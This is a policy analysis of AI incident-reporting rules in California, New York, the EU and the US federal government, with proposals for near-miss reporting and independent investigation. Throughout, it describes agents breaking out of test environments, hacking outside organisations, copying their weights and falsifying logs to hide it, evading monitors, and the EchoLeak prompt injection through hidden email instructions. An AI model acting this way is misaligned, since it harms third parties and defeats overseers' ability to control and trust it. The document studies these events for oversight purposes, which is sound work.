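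Incident reports in New York are exempt from the state's public records law. The office will publish anonymized, aggregated information every year from January 1, 2028, along with any changes it recommends to the law. Unlike OES under California's reporting section, the office can charge large developers for the cost of running the system and consider additional reporting requirements, including information about what happens after a critical safety incident.

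### The EU's AI Act and Code of Practice

The AI Act defines a serious incident by its consequences. Under the definition that SpringLex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* reproduces, an AI system's malfunction, or another incident involving the system, counts as serious if it causes one of these outcomes, even indirectly:

- a death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
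- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The EU definition covers some kinds of misuse that the American laws leave out. Suppose a model gives a criminal detailed help in killing one person. Nobody lost control of the model and the death toll is far below 50, so the case would not be a critical safety incident in California or New York. In the EU it could be a serious incident, because the model may have led indirectly to a death.

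Article 55(1)(c) applies to providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable models. They must "keep track of, document, and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures (SpringLex, 2024). Providers report to the AI Office and, as appropriate, to national authorities. Recital 115 refers to incidents caused by the "development or use" of a model, so a failure during testing can count.

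Article 73 uses the same definition of a serious incident as Article 55 but imposes a separate reporting duty. It applies to providers of high-risk AI systems (Future of Life Institute, *Article 73*), who report to national market surveillance authorities. If a developer's model helps power a high-risk product, the company selling the product may have to report under Article 73 while the developer reports under Article 55.

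Article 55 does not say how long "undue delay" is. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way to show compliance with the Act, is much more specific. Kodama and Chen list OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among its signatories. Meta declined to sign, so it must show compliance by other adequate means.

The Code's Commitment 9, in the text of the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, sets deadlines for a first report that depend on what the model was involved in:

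- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights or a model's copying of its own weights out of secure storage
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations.

The time limit runs from when the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement. The developer must report even without proof if it suspects a causal link "with reasonable likelihood". The final report is due within 60 days of the incident's resolution, which is when the developer has adopted measures to repair the harm, where possible, and to assess and reduce the related risks. A slow repair therefore delays the final report, but the four-weekly updates continue until then.

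The European Commission published a reporting template on November 4, 2025, with fields that follow Commitment 9, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025). The law firm act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists nine items of information. Seven belong in the first report:

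1. the start and end dates
2. the harm and who suffered it
3. the chain of events
4. the model involved
5. the available evidence of the model's involvement
6. what the developer has done or intends to do
7. what it recommends that the authorities do.

The other two items can come later: a root cause analysis that covers the model's outputs, the inputs that led to them and any safeguards that failed, and any related pattern from the developer's monitoring, such as data on near misses. A developer that lacks some of this information must record the gap in its report. Because reports come in stages, act legal would have expected a field for whether a report is initial, intermediate or final.

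Signatories recognize in the Code that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. The Act's confidentiality rules cover what they submit, and Commitment 9 does not require anyone to publish it. The Commission's enforcement powers over these models began on August 2, 2026, a year after the duties took effect, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Fines can reach 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026).

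| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act and Code of Practice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Four kinds of critical safety incident | The same four kinds | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights obligations. The Code also sets a deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, then updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolution |
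| Recipient | OES; a suitable authority, such as the police, for 24-hour notices | An office in the Department of Financial Services; a suitable authority for 24-hour notices | The AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| Publication | Anonymized annual report from January 2027 | Anonymized annual report from January 2028 | None required |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation, for large developers | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation, for large developers | 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

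### Events that count before anyone gets hurt

Not all of these triggers require harm. In California and New York, a model that deceives its developer can cause a reportable incident, but only if the deception is meant to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring and shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Lying to a customer is not enough. The developer is usually the first to judge whether the deception shows that increased risk.

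Suppose an agent working on a company's own code copies its weights to an outside server and falsifies the logs to hide the transfer. Even if nobody is hurt, the false logs could make this a critical safety incident in California and New York. If the agent had copied the weights without hiding anything, the event would probably not qualify in either state, even though the weights would be just as exposed. Theft of the weights by a human would not qualify either, unless it led to death or injury. The Code sets a five-day deadline for all three cases if the breach is serious.

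The EU's duty to report stolen weights is less certain than the Code suggests. The Act's definition of a serious incident does not mention cybersecurity breaches, and under the Code's glossary the Act's definitions prevail over any competing interpretation. A developer could therefore argue that it must report a theft of weights only if the theft leads to one of the harms in the Act. On that reading, the five-day deadline would only speed up reports of breaches that did serious damage. The drafters probably intended a broader duty, since they specifically named the theft of weights, but a company that wants to stay silent could still rely on the narrower reading.

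A breach of fundamental-rights obligations can also occur without physical or financial damage. The Code defines near misses as situations where a serious incident could have happened but did not. They do not require a separate report anywhere.

### The arguments for a narrow duty

Companies that face fines need to know in advance what they must report. In California and New York, three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm, which is much easier to establish than whether an agent's conduct was worrying. By contrast, the federal guidance's definition of a control incident depends on whether an agent took "significant" actions that nobody told it to take, and two careful engineers could disagree about that. Such disagreement doesn't matter much in voluntary guidance, but it would if a wrong answer could cost the company $1 million.

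However, the laws are less clear than this argument suggests. New York's act defines 16 terms but not "loss of control". The deception trigger is the hardest to apply because a developer has to decide whether a model's behaviour shows "materially increased" risk of a catastrophe that has not happened. In Europe, companies have to work out what makes harm "serious". The Commission issued draft guidance on serious incidents in September 2025 (DLA Piper, *European Commission seeks feedback on draft guidance on serious AI incidents*, 2025), but it concerns Article 73. The European Commission (2025) states that the draft does not cover incidents involving general-purpose models with systemic risk.

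Another argument for a narrow duty is that it puts little burden on companies. OES's form has four items, and few companies will have to fill it in. California and New York can also accept a federal reporting standard instead of their own if it is at least substantially equivalent, which could spare AI companies the kind of duplicate reporting that US cybersecurity rules require. New York would still receive a copy of every report filed under the federal standard. California's law doesn't require copies, so a developer that used the federal standard might never report to OES.

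Anthropic supported SB 53 partly because it would make competitors follow practices that Anthropic and several others had already adopted. It warned that without the law, developers of increasingly powerful models could face growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programs to compete. A legal duty limited to the most serious incidents is enough to set a minimum standard for reporting them.

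Business groups thought even SB 53 went too far. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations objected that a company may not know all the facts within 15 days. They wanted companies to have at least 60 days to correct violations before any penalty, and said a $1 million fine would be excessive for what might be a paperwork error. Companies' right to amend a report resolves much of the concern about the deadline, and the EU's phased reports resolve it better. But the objections show how much resistance a broader duty would meet. Supporters of SB 53 can fairly point out that Newsom vetoed the broader SB 1047 and signed their bill into law.

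The strongest argument is probably that officials have limited attention. OES must review every incident report developers submit. Suppose one company's agents carry out a million tasks a day, and one task in 100,000 ends with an agent crossing a boundary without doing any damage. That company alone would have ten such events a day, or 150 in each 15-day reporting period. An emergency office that had to read about all of them could easily miss a serious incident.

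The EU has a similar constraint. When the experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter finished in July 2025, they warned that AI Office staff constantly faced urgent deadlines, and recommended expanding its AI safety unit to 100 people. They had written the chapter assuming that only 5 to 15 companies would face its obligations. But the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its training exceeds 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and they cited estimates that hundreds of models would exceed that threshold within a few years. More companies would mean more reports even if the definition of a serious incident stayed the same.

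Finally, a report on how an agent got past a company's defences can help someone else do the same. The business groups worried that criminals or foreign adversaries could get hold of the quarterly summaries that large developers send to OES. California's expert working group on frontier models, whose report shaped SB 53, advised developers to disclose specific vulnerabilities carefully and give advance notice to those who can fix them. Requiring fewer reports would keep more of these details out of government files. The risk of misuse is a good reason to limit who can read a report and what officials publish, but a weaker reason to keep the government from receiving one, since California already accepts sensitive summaries every quarter and restricts them to a few staff.

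### Learning from events below the threshold

The main objection is that most of the lessons come from events too minor to require a report. An agent that breaks out of a test environment and emails a stranger may reveal a flaw that a more capable agent could later use to do serious damage. If nobody gets hurt and the agent doesn't deceive its developer, California and New York require no report. The EU probably doesn't either, unless the breakout amounts to a serious cybersecurity breach.

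The committee's analysis of SB 53 describes the reporting system as a way to identify and reduce potential harms "before escalating into catastrophes". But three of the law's four reporting triggers require someone to suffer harm first, partly because of the late amendments. The working group had recommended combining mandatory reports from developers with voluntary reports from users to gather as much evidence as possible. California kept both channels but gave them the same narrow definition of an incident.

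The reports California does receive may not be very informative either. The reporting section requires a developer to describe what happened but not to explain why. Other developers will see at most an anonymized annual summary. The EU's root cause analysis is much more useful, but it goes to officials, and the Code does not require them to share the lessons with other companies.

Defenders of limited duties can reply that a legal duty is the wrong tool for learning from incidents. If one system can rarely serve both learning and accountability, as Wei and Heim concluded, the state should demand reports where it needs to act or impose penalties, and companies should share smaller failures through channels where they risk less by being candid. The laws do not prevent such sharing. Under the Code, near misses can also trigger a review of a company's safety framework, and near-miss data connected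 to a serious incident belongs in the report on that incident.

This argument is a good answer to the proposal that every near miss should go to an enforcement agency. But it depends on the other channels working, and a narrow law doesn't make companies use them. A developer with many near misses but no serious incident need not send the AI Office an incident report about any of them, so officials may learn of the pattern only after something much worse has happened.

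The reply also doesn't justify leaving out events that are serious in themselves. The theft of a frontier model's weights is potentially irreversible, and because such thefts are rare and easy to define, requiring companies to report every one would add little burden or uncertainty. California and New York could add this requirement without requiring reports of near misses in general. New York's new office may be able to add it by regulation, depending on how courts read its power to consider additional reporting requirements.

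## The case for voluntary disclosure under government guidance

Reporting laws are narrow and don't cover most incidents. In 2026 the US federal government began building other channels for reporting them, without new legislation. Supporters of this approach want developers to disclose incidents voluntarily, following practices that officials have written with industry's help. The government advises companies and receives their reports, but it does not fine companies that don't report.

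### The ten federal practices

In October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA published guidance mainly for organizations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. According to *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (gHale, 2026), the guidance especially concerns unreleased models and models with reduced safeguards. Developers often switch off a model's usual refusals to test how well it can hack, so some of the riskiest agents run inside the companies that build them. The agencies group their ten practices into five stages.

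| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and implement technical controls<br>2. Build organizational and personnel readiness |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity<br>4. Validate and secure the monitors |
| Respond | 5. Collect, retain and analyze evidence<br>6. Mitigate and shut down undesired activity |
| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before agents resume |
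| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties<br>9. Notify government<br>10. Share information publicly |

The agencies advise companies to give agents only the access they need, to route their network traffic through a monitored gateway, and to tell them clearly where the task ends. These steps also help with reporting, because a control incident is a breach of limits that the company itself set, and a company that has written its limits down can later establish whether an agent crossed one. The federal definition also covers implicit limits, so a company can't avoid having incidents by keeping its rules vague, but if the rules are vague, its staff may disagree about what they were.

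The agencies tell each company to set indicators, criteria and severity scores for incidents and near misses before anything goes wrong. Severity depends on factors such as what the agent did and how much it affected systems inside or outside the company, and some of the ten practices may apply only to more severe incidents. But the agencies have left common scores for future work. Suppose an agent gets out of its test environment and reads files on the company's own servers without changing anything. A company that scores incidents by damage would rate this near the bottom, while one that scores them by which barrier failed might rate it near the top. If both companies notify the government only of severe incidents, officials will hear from only one, and may wrongly conclude that the other has better controls.

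Hoefer explains that companies should keep tamper-resistant logs as evidence, reconstruct what the agents did, find the root cause and write an after-action report. Ordinary logs are risky because the agent under investigation may have been able to edit them. The agencies also recommend running agents on single-use infrastructure where possible, but wiping a machine after each task can destroy evidence. A company that follows both recommendations has to copy its logs elsewhere while the agent is still working.

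Restoring systems from a clean backup often works after an ordinary cyberattack, but it is less helpful after a control incident because the same model on the same task may well do the same thing again. Companies should therefore check and strengthen containment before letting agents resume work. The company decides when containment is strong enough, although the agencies also advise working with independent auditors and evaluators, who could test that judgment.

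The three reporting practices serve readers with different needs. Imagine an agent breaks into a supplier's server during a test and copies customer records. The supplier needs to know quickly which accounts the agent used, and when, so it can search its own logs. Officials want to know whether the same thing has happened elsewhere. The public needs an account of what happened and what the company has changed, but not working instructions for the break-in. Hoefer describes channels through which companies can report incidents and near misses to NIST, the NSA and CISA, none of which regulates AI companies.

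The agencies have not been entirely consistent about what counts as a control incident. The NSA (2026) press release on the guidance describes control incidents as significant actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent, but the guidance itself counts incidents whether or not they affect an outside party. A company that read only the press release might not report a break-out that stayed within its own network, which is the sort of early warning the guidance was meant to capture.

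### Work left for later

The agencies' list of future work also includes using AI systems to attack-test the controls on critical systems. For now, they advise using AI for such tests only where an agent that strays from its task could not harm a critical system.

More than 400 people from government, industry, academia and elsewhere attended a NIST workshop on May 14, 2026, where other gaps came up. NIST published the findings in November as Internal Report 8621. According to *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), NIST's bulletin announcing the report, participants discussed attacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions, a much wider range than the October guidance covers. They also discussed current practice, existing guidelines, gaps in preparedness and response, and who is responsible for what.

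The future work NIST identifies includes updating its general guidelines on cybersecurity incidents, exploring new resources to help model developers prepare, and doing more on monitoring, evidence collection and information sharing. It also includes clarifying how developers, deployers and users should divide responsibility, which could matter a great deal for reporting. If a bank runs an agent built on a developer's model and the agent makes unauthorized payments, the bank may hold the payment records while the developer has the expertise to explain the model's behaviour, so each could reasonably expect the other to report.

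### The White House task force

President Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force after meeting the leaders of the largest AI companies, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia had signed a White House accord in late September. Fischer and Presta write that the companies committed to four layers of controls and audits in the accord, which Trump has called "morally binding".

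The task force made its first demand of developers in October, after Anthropic disclosed its model's visa applications. It told AI companies to report any rogue behaviour by their products and remedy it immediately (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). Its leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

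At its first official meeting, on October 15, the task force adopted a charter that gives it 120 days, until about mid-February 2027, to decide how the government should handle the technology. Emil Michael, the defence undersecretary and a vice chair of the group, took on building a reporting system. Stan writes that it should give officials early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and other problems. It would therefore cover attacks on models, which the three agencies' guidance largely leaves out. The task force also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers, partly on "model control and accountability", but did not discuss new laws or rules.

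Michael's system was still unfinished a month later. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news item from an AI software company, describes a closed-door meeting in mid-November at which he discussed continuing work with AI companies on standard reporting protocols. The task force also urged federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for the next 12 months for companies that voluntarily report critical incidents. Officials feared that the existing standards for regulatory action were outdated and discouraged companies from sharing information. If this account is right, the task force went from making threats to proposing incentives in about five weeks.

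The White House has since pushed regulators to encourage voluntary sharing of cybersecurity information more broadly. *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing* (Geller, 2026) reports that the government worries it knows too little about mounting threats, and that the problem could get worse if a key law expires.

The arrangement was still uncomfortable for developers in late 2026, because the task force had told them to report rogue behaviour but had not finished the protocols for doing so. Reporting was also not entirely voluntary. The Information's *Pentagon's Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don't Cooperate* describes an interview in which Michael said he would use a range of executive tools, including export controls, against companies that did not cooperate. A company facing that threat has a strong reason to report something, but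 it is less sure what to report than it would be under a narrow statute.

### Sharing through the Frontier Model Forum

Developers can also warn each other without going through the government. The Frontier Model Forum has had a mandate since its founding to set up secure channels for this. According to its slides for the NIST workshop, the sharing arrangement covers three kinds of information:

- vulnerabilities and weaknesses, meaning exploitable flaws that undermine a model's safety, security or intended function, such as jailbreaks and poisoned training data
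- threats of unauthorized access to models or manipulation of them, including methods of attack and technical signs of an intrusion
- capabilities of concern, meaning abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as advanced hacking or help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

A company that finds a jailbreak can use this arrangement to warn competitors whose models may have the same weakness. Those competitors can ask questions and share what they find in return.

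Control incidents don't fit neatly into any of these categories. If an agent escapes through a flaw in widely used test software, the flaw is clearly a vulnerability and other developers should hear about it. But if the software worked as designed and the agent got out because it kept looking for another way to finish a blocked task, there may be no particular flaw to pass on, even though other developers would want to know about the behaviour. A company could describe the behaviour as a weakness or a capability of concern, but the Forum's slides don't list incidents as a separate category.

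The Forum warns governments not to let information sharing accidentally trigger reporting duties. New York's deadline helps explain the concern, because an engineer's message to a competitor could become evidence of when the company formed a "reasonable belief" that a critical safety incident had occurred. Lawyers would then want to approve every message, which would slow the warnings. The Forum also advises against deadlines too short for thorough analysis, and against assuming that a reporting mandate can replace the capacity to respond.

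### Why guidance might work better than a statute

Agencies can revise guidance much faster than legislators can revise a law. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a think tank, observed that technical expertise in advanced AI is concentrated in a handful of companies while the government is trying to catch up. It added that accelerating progress makes evidence-based policy harder, and recommended that the government build its capacity to manage risks and respond to incidents without overregulating. It also called the status quo insufficient, so its analysis supports more government involvement as well as flexible rules.

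A statutory reporting mandate can take years to come into effect. Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act in 2022, but the rule needed to implement it was still waiting for White House review in November 2026, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). In the meantime, CISA updated its existing reporting form to collect more detail on attackers' techniques. The AI guidance, by contrast, came out five months after the NIST workshop. It is labelled version 1.0, and its drafters expect new technical solutions to change the details.

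Statutes can take effect quickly, as California's SB 53 did three months after the governor signed it. But lawmakers wrote its definition of a critical safety incident before the break-outs of 2026, and Fischer and Presta find that no break-out so far has clearly met it. An Illinois law that takes effect at the start of 2027 uses essentially the same definition as California and New York, so updating it everywhere could take three separate efforts. The federal agencies needed only to agree among themselves on a definition that covers break-outs.

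Developers also hold most of the evidence. They have the logs, the model and the staff who designed the test, so an official who receives a two-line notice can't reconstruct what happened without their help. When they cooperate, outsiders can learn a lot. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI published a technical report and let METR investigate. Even GovAI, which wants stronger requirements, says that limited, voluntary investigations of this kind produced concrete lessons about what must change. California officials had said that the incident did not meet the state's mandatory reporting threshold.

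Companies can also voluntarily share details with the government that would be dangerous in a public filing. A developer could show CISA exactly how an agent got through a gateway and help it warn other users of the same product before criminals learn of the flaw. However, this is mostly an argument for confidentiality, which California and New York already give to mandatory reports. A stronger argument for voluntary disclosure is that companies may answer follow-up questions more freely when the official asking them cannot impose a fine.

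The White House has released a voluntary document with leading AI companies. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considers the document in many ways a positive step towards a self-regulatory standard, but says that other questions about governing frontier AI remain unanswered.

### Dependence on goodwill

The voluntary system works only if companies choose to use it, including when a report would embarrass them. Fischer and Presta describe two recent cases of late disclosure. After discovering that one of its agents had breached a statistics portal run by Australia's Medicare system, OpenAI waited a month to tell the government, then emailed a general public inbox. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside lab's test, and did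 so only when The Wall Street Journal asked for comment.

OpenAI apologized to Australia and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner instead of waiting to finish its internal investigation. The admission is useful because a company that wants to be accurate will often be tempted to wait. It also qualifies the Forum's advice to allow time for thorough analysis, since an affected party can act on an incomplete warning. But the apology doesn't commit other developers to anything, and nothing in the federal guidance lets an agency penalize the next company that waits a month.

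The disclosures that companies have made are also limited evidence that voluntary reporting works. Anthropic itself reported the visa applications to the government, and supporters of voluntary reporting can fairly cite this as a success, but nobody outside the companies can count the incidents they didn't disclose. A developer that discloses ten incidents may be more careless than a competitor that discloses none, or it may be looking harder and reporting more honestly. As long as the public can't tell which, companies that disclose incidents risk looking worse than those that don't.

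The benefits to companies are uncertain too. A 2026 executive order invites developers to submit their models for government testing before release, and Law360's *Trump's AI Cyber Directive Leaves Cos. Guessing At Upside* reports that unanswered questions about the trade-offs cast doubt on whether the arrangement will work. Incident reporting has a similar problem. The task force's proposed relief from regulatory liability would give companies something in return, but it is advice to federal agencies, covers only regulatory action, and initially lasts a year. A developer that finds a serious failure in the eleventh month of that relief may not know how agencies will treat its report after the year ends.

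The people and organizations that agents harm have the least say under voluntary disclosure. *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (Parnes, 2026) argues that NIST's guidance leaves victims exposed. The guidance is written mainly for organizations that train and test agents, not for a hospital or police department that finds an agent in its systems.

The agencies advise developers to coordinate with affected parties and to open channels for outside reports, and NSA says the guidance is particularly important for network defenders. The advice to developers would help victims if companies followed it. But an affected organization often cannot tell that an intruder was an AI agent, let alone whose agent it was, so it may not know which company's channel to use. It therefore depends on the developer to make contact first, but can't insist on this under voluntary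 guidance.

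## The case for reporting near misses and requiring independent investigation

Like victims, officials and other developers depend on companies to disclose what went wrong, but the reporting laws cover few of the events they could learn from. Some researchers therefore want the law to require reports of many more events, including ones that harmed nobody, and independent investigations of the worst ones. Zaheed Kara's September 2026 brief for GovAI sets out this view in seven recommendations to policymakers in US states and the EU.

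Kara thinks even the EU's rules, which are broader than the American ones, fall short. OpenAI notified EU authorities after its agents broke into Hugging Face, but the rules did not require an outside investigation or require developers to routinely share what they learn with each other.

### Which events companies would report

GovAI's first recommendation is to make companies report near misses. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and less than 1% caused major harm. By another estimate they cite, near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events. Nobody has established that AI incidents follow the same pattern, but if they do, a law that requires companies to report only harmful incidents would leave nearly all the evidence unreported.

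In *AI Incidents*, a brief for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, Dixon and Frase (2025) give the example of a near miss in which a self-driving car fails to stop at a stop sign but no other car happens to be there. The failure is the same as in a crash, and a report of it could also show what prevented the harm. Dixon and Frase would make reporting mandatory for incidents and near misses but voluntary for hazards, meaning unsafe conditions that have not yet led to any event.

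Neither California nor the EU has such a duty. Their rules also provide no way to add up related incidents that each fall below the threshold, according to a comparison by Gomez and colleagues summarized in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026). The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) found that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries it assessed had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

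The current laws also have a timing problem. Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that a company often can't tell whether an agent practised deception, or whether its behaviour shows increased risk, without the information that a report is supposed to produce. They would base the duty to report on how much an event is likely to change what officials or the public understand about the risks. This would cover unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced ability in biology or hacking, and failures of safety or security. They think the law can reasonably cover more events because the state reports require so little.

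GovAI's second recommendation is to cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. Existing rules partly cover these, but most of their harm-based triggers were written with harm to the public in mind. Arnold and Llerena argue that developers will probably be the first and most sophisticated users of their own models, often with fewer safeguards than customers get. The think tank IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* likewise recommends governing internal deployment. By contrast, *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) covered only incidents after deployment, so it would have missed break-outs by unreleased models.

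### Investigators and their evidence

GovAI's third recommendation is that independent investigators examine sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. Dixon and Frase want a standing agency for this, similar to the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents in the United States but does not regulate the companies involved. The agency could establish facts that a company may not know when it files its report, such as which safeguards failed, how many people were at risk, and whether the same failure had gone unnoticed before.

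After an agent breaks out of a test environment, Arnold and Llerena would want to know how hard the environment was to escape, whether the agent's instructions or incentives encouraged the behaviour, and whether the company had seen anything similar. Other developers also need these answers, because they should check their own configurations if the environment was badly configured, and may need to stop running similar tests if it was well built. The company has a stake in the answer, since a weak environment makes it look careless and a strong one makes its model look dangerous.

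Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, divide the possible causes of an incident into three groups:

- system factors, such as training data, training methods, the developer's standing instructions to the model, and the scaffolding (code that connects the model to its tools)
- contextual factors, such as an unclear task, excessive access to tools, or malicious text on a web page
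- cognitive errors, in which the agent fails to notice something, misunderstands it, chooses badly or carries out a plan incorrectly.

The "cognitive" label refers to visible flaws in behaviour and does not imply that agents think like people. One incident can have causes in all three groups. Ezell and colleagues illustrate this with EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. An attacker had put the email in an inbox that Copilot could read, and the scaffolding failed to filter it. But the public advisories did not establish whether Copilot mistook the hidden text for a legitimate request or recognized it as malicious and complied anyway. Investigators would need the agent's logs and reasoning to find out.

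Much of that material is private or commercially sensitive, so Ezell and colleagues propose that companies include some of it in the report and keep the rest for investigators.

| Evidence | In the report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Redacted or non-sensitive parts | All inputs and outputs of the model and the other components, with times and identifiers |
| System documentation and access | Exact versions, links to public documents, non-sensitive settings | Training and design records, a log of changes, and secure access for reconstructing serious incidents |
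| Tools | What each tool was and what it let the agent do | What the agent did or tried to do with it, what came back, and how the agent got access |

This division works only if the evidence still exists, and GovAI's fifth recommendation is that the law specify what data developers must preserve. According to Ezell and colleagues, in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its usage policies. Some approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI could have no data stored. A 30-day limit would be too short for a case like the false tip to the Philadelphia police, which took about two months to detect. However, a company may keep records of its own tests longer than customers' data. Ezell and colleagues suggest a default retention period that companies extend if an investigation needs it, and longer storage for agents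 that do riskier work, such as spending money.

Wider reporting could reduce the evidence unless a rule requires companies to preserve incident records. Wei and Heim note that companies may deliberately keep fewer records if they expect the records to be used against them in court.

GovAI also recommends more reliable agent attribution, or ways to establish whose agent did something. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) describes two tools for this, identifiers attached to agents and logs of their actions. A hospital that found an agent in its systems could use the identifier to trace the developer, and websites could turn away agents without one. But an agent that has already broken out of its test environment might also drop its identifier or use stolen credentials. Some security researchers cited in *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) argue that developers should treat the model as an untrusted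 component and have the surrounding system enforce the limits. Under that approach, the company's network would attach the identifier where the agent couldn't remove it. Investigators could also compare the victim's logs with the developer's, if both still had them.

### Candour and repairs

GovAI's sixth recommendation is to pilot safe harbors, which would limit the legal penalties for companies that report early and candidly. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) similarly suggests giving companies that disclose near misses liability protection or credit from regulators for good faith. Wei and Heim found a consensus in the safety literature against punishing people for reporting their own near misses, since these caused no harm.

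Finally, GovAI would require developers to make plans to fix failures, have someone check that they carried out the changes, and ensure the lessons reach the rest of the industry. For example, a company that promised after a break-out to route all its agents' traffic through a monitored gateway would later have to show that it had done so. The 2025 proposal for a national security incident regime would give government a bigger role by involving an agency in amending a developer's safety procedures.

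Arnold and Llerena focus on getting information to people who can use it, because a report that stays in a state office with little authority brings most of the burdens of reporting and few of the benefits. They would let officials warn vulnerable companies and, where appropriate, the public. They also note that Article 78(5) of the EU's AI Act allows European authorities to share confidential information with other countries under confidentiality agreements. American officials could therefore learn about incidents at American companies from European authorities.

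### Disagreements among the designs

Supporters of wider reporting disagree about whether near-miss reports should be mandatory. Dixon and Frase think they should be, as does GovAI. Wei and Heim accept that they could be, but note that near-miss systems in other industries tend to be voluntary and that mandatory systems usually cover severe harm. An earlier CSET paper proposed combining mandatory, voluntary and public reporting.

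This disagreement partly reflects different goals. Wei and Heim break down the design of a reporting system into seven choices:

1. whether the goal is to learn from incidents or hold someone accountable
2. who submits and receives reports
3. whether the system covers safety, security or rights
4. how close to harm an event must come
5. whether reporting is mandatory or voluntary
6. whether reporters are anonymous
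7. what happens after a report arrives.

The first choice limits most of the others. GovAI wants a legal duty backed by follow-up, which suits accountability, and also a safe harbor, which suits learning. Wei and Heim would probably advise separate systems for the two. A single system might still work if the safe harbor covered near misses and the usual penalties applied to companies that concealed them, but companies would have to trust regulators to respect that distinction.

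The designs also differ on how much a report should contain. Dixon and Frase list nine components, including the type of harm, its mechanism, seven measures of severity, technical documents and an ethical assessment. The severity measures include how many people the system affected, for how long, and whether the damage is repairable. Most of these would be blank or speculative for an agent that got out of its test environment and hurt nobody. Ezell and colleagues' list suits such a case better because it focuses on what the agent did and which tools it used. However, they define an incident by its harm and take no position on whether the law should cover near misses.

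### Support for wider rules

In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was the first major AI company to call for changes to the law. OpenAI wanted the law to cover frontier models still in training or evaluation and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development.

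OpenAI's definition of a serious incident is narrow. It covers only conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. The word "could" allows for some near misses. But the definition would probably exclude the visa applications and the false police tip, because neither is known to have exposed confidential information. It would also exclude an agent that roamed around OpenAI's own network, since no third party would be involved. GovAI's recommendations could cover all of these cases.

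Governor Newsom has moved closer to GovAI's position. On September 18 he ordered state agencies to recommend changes to the law, including how to make companies report "a range of loss-of-control incidents" (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to draft new AI safety rules*). The resulting recommendations include wider incident reporting, independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, and a state power to order an emergency shutdown (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). The governor's announcement does not specify which additional incidents companies would report, and most of the recommendations would need new legislation.

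Less has happened at the federal level. The White House's framework for overseeing the most powerful models had no process for public incident reporting, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). In Congress, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23 with four cosponsors from both parties. The bill grew out of a 269-page discussion draft published seven weeks earlier (*Congress moves at tech pace*). RadarFirst, which sells incident-management software, describes serious-incident reporting as one of the bill's aims.

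Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares a revised FRONTIER Act with two other federal proposals, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. None of the three would override stronger state laws, so California could still require wider reporting if Congress passed one of them.

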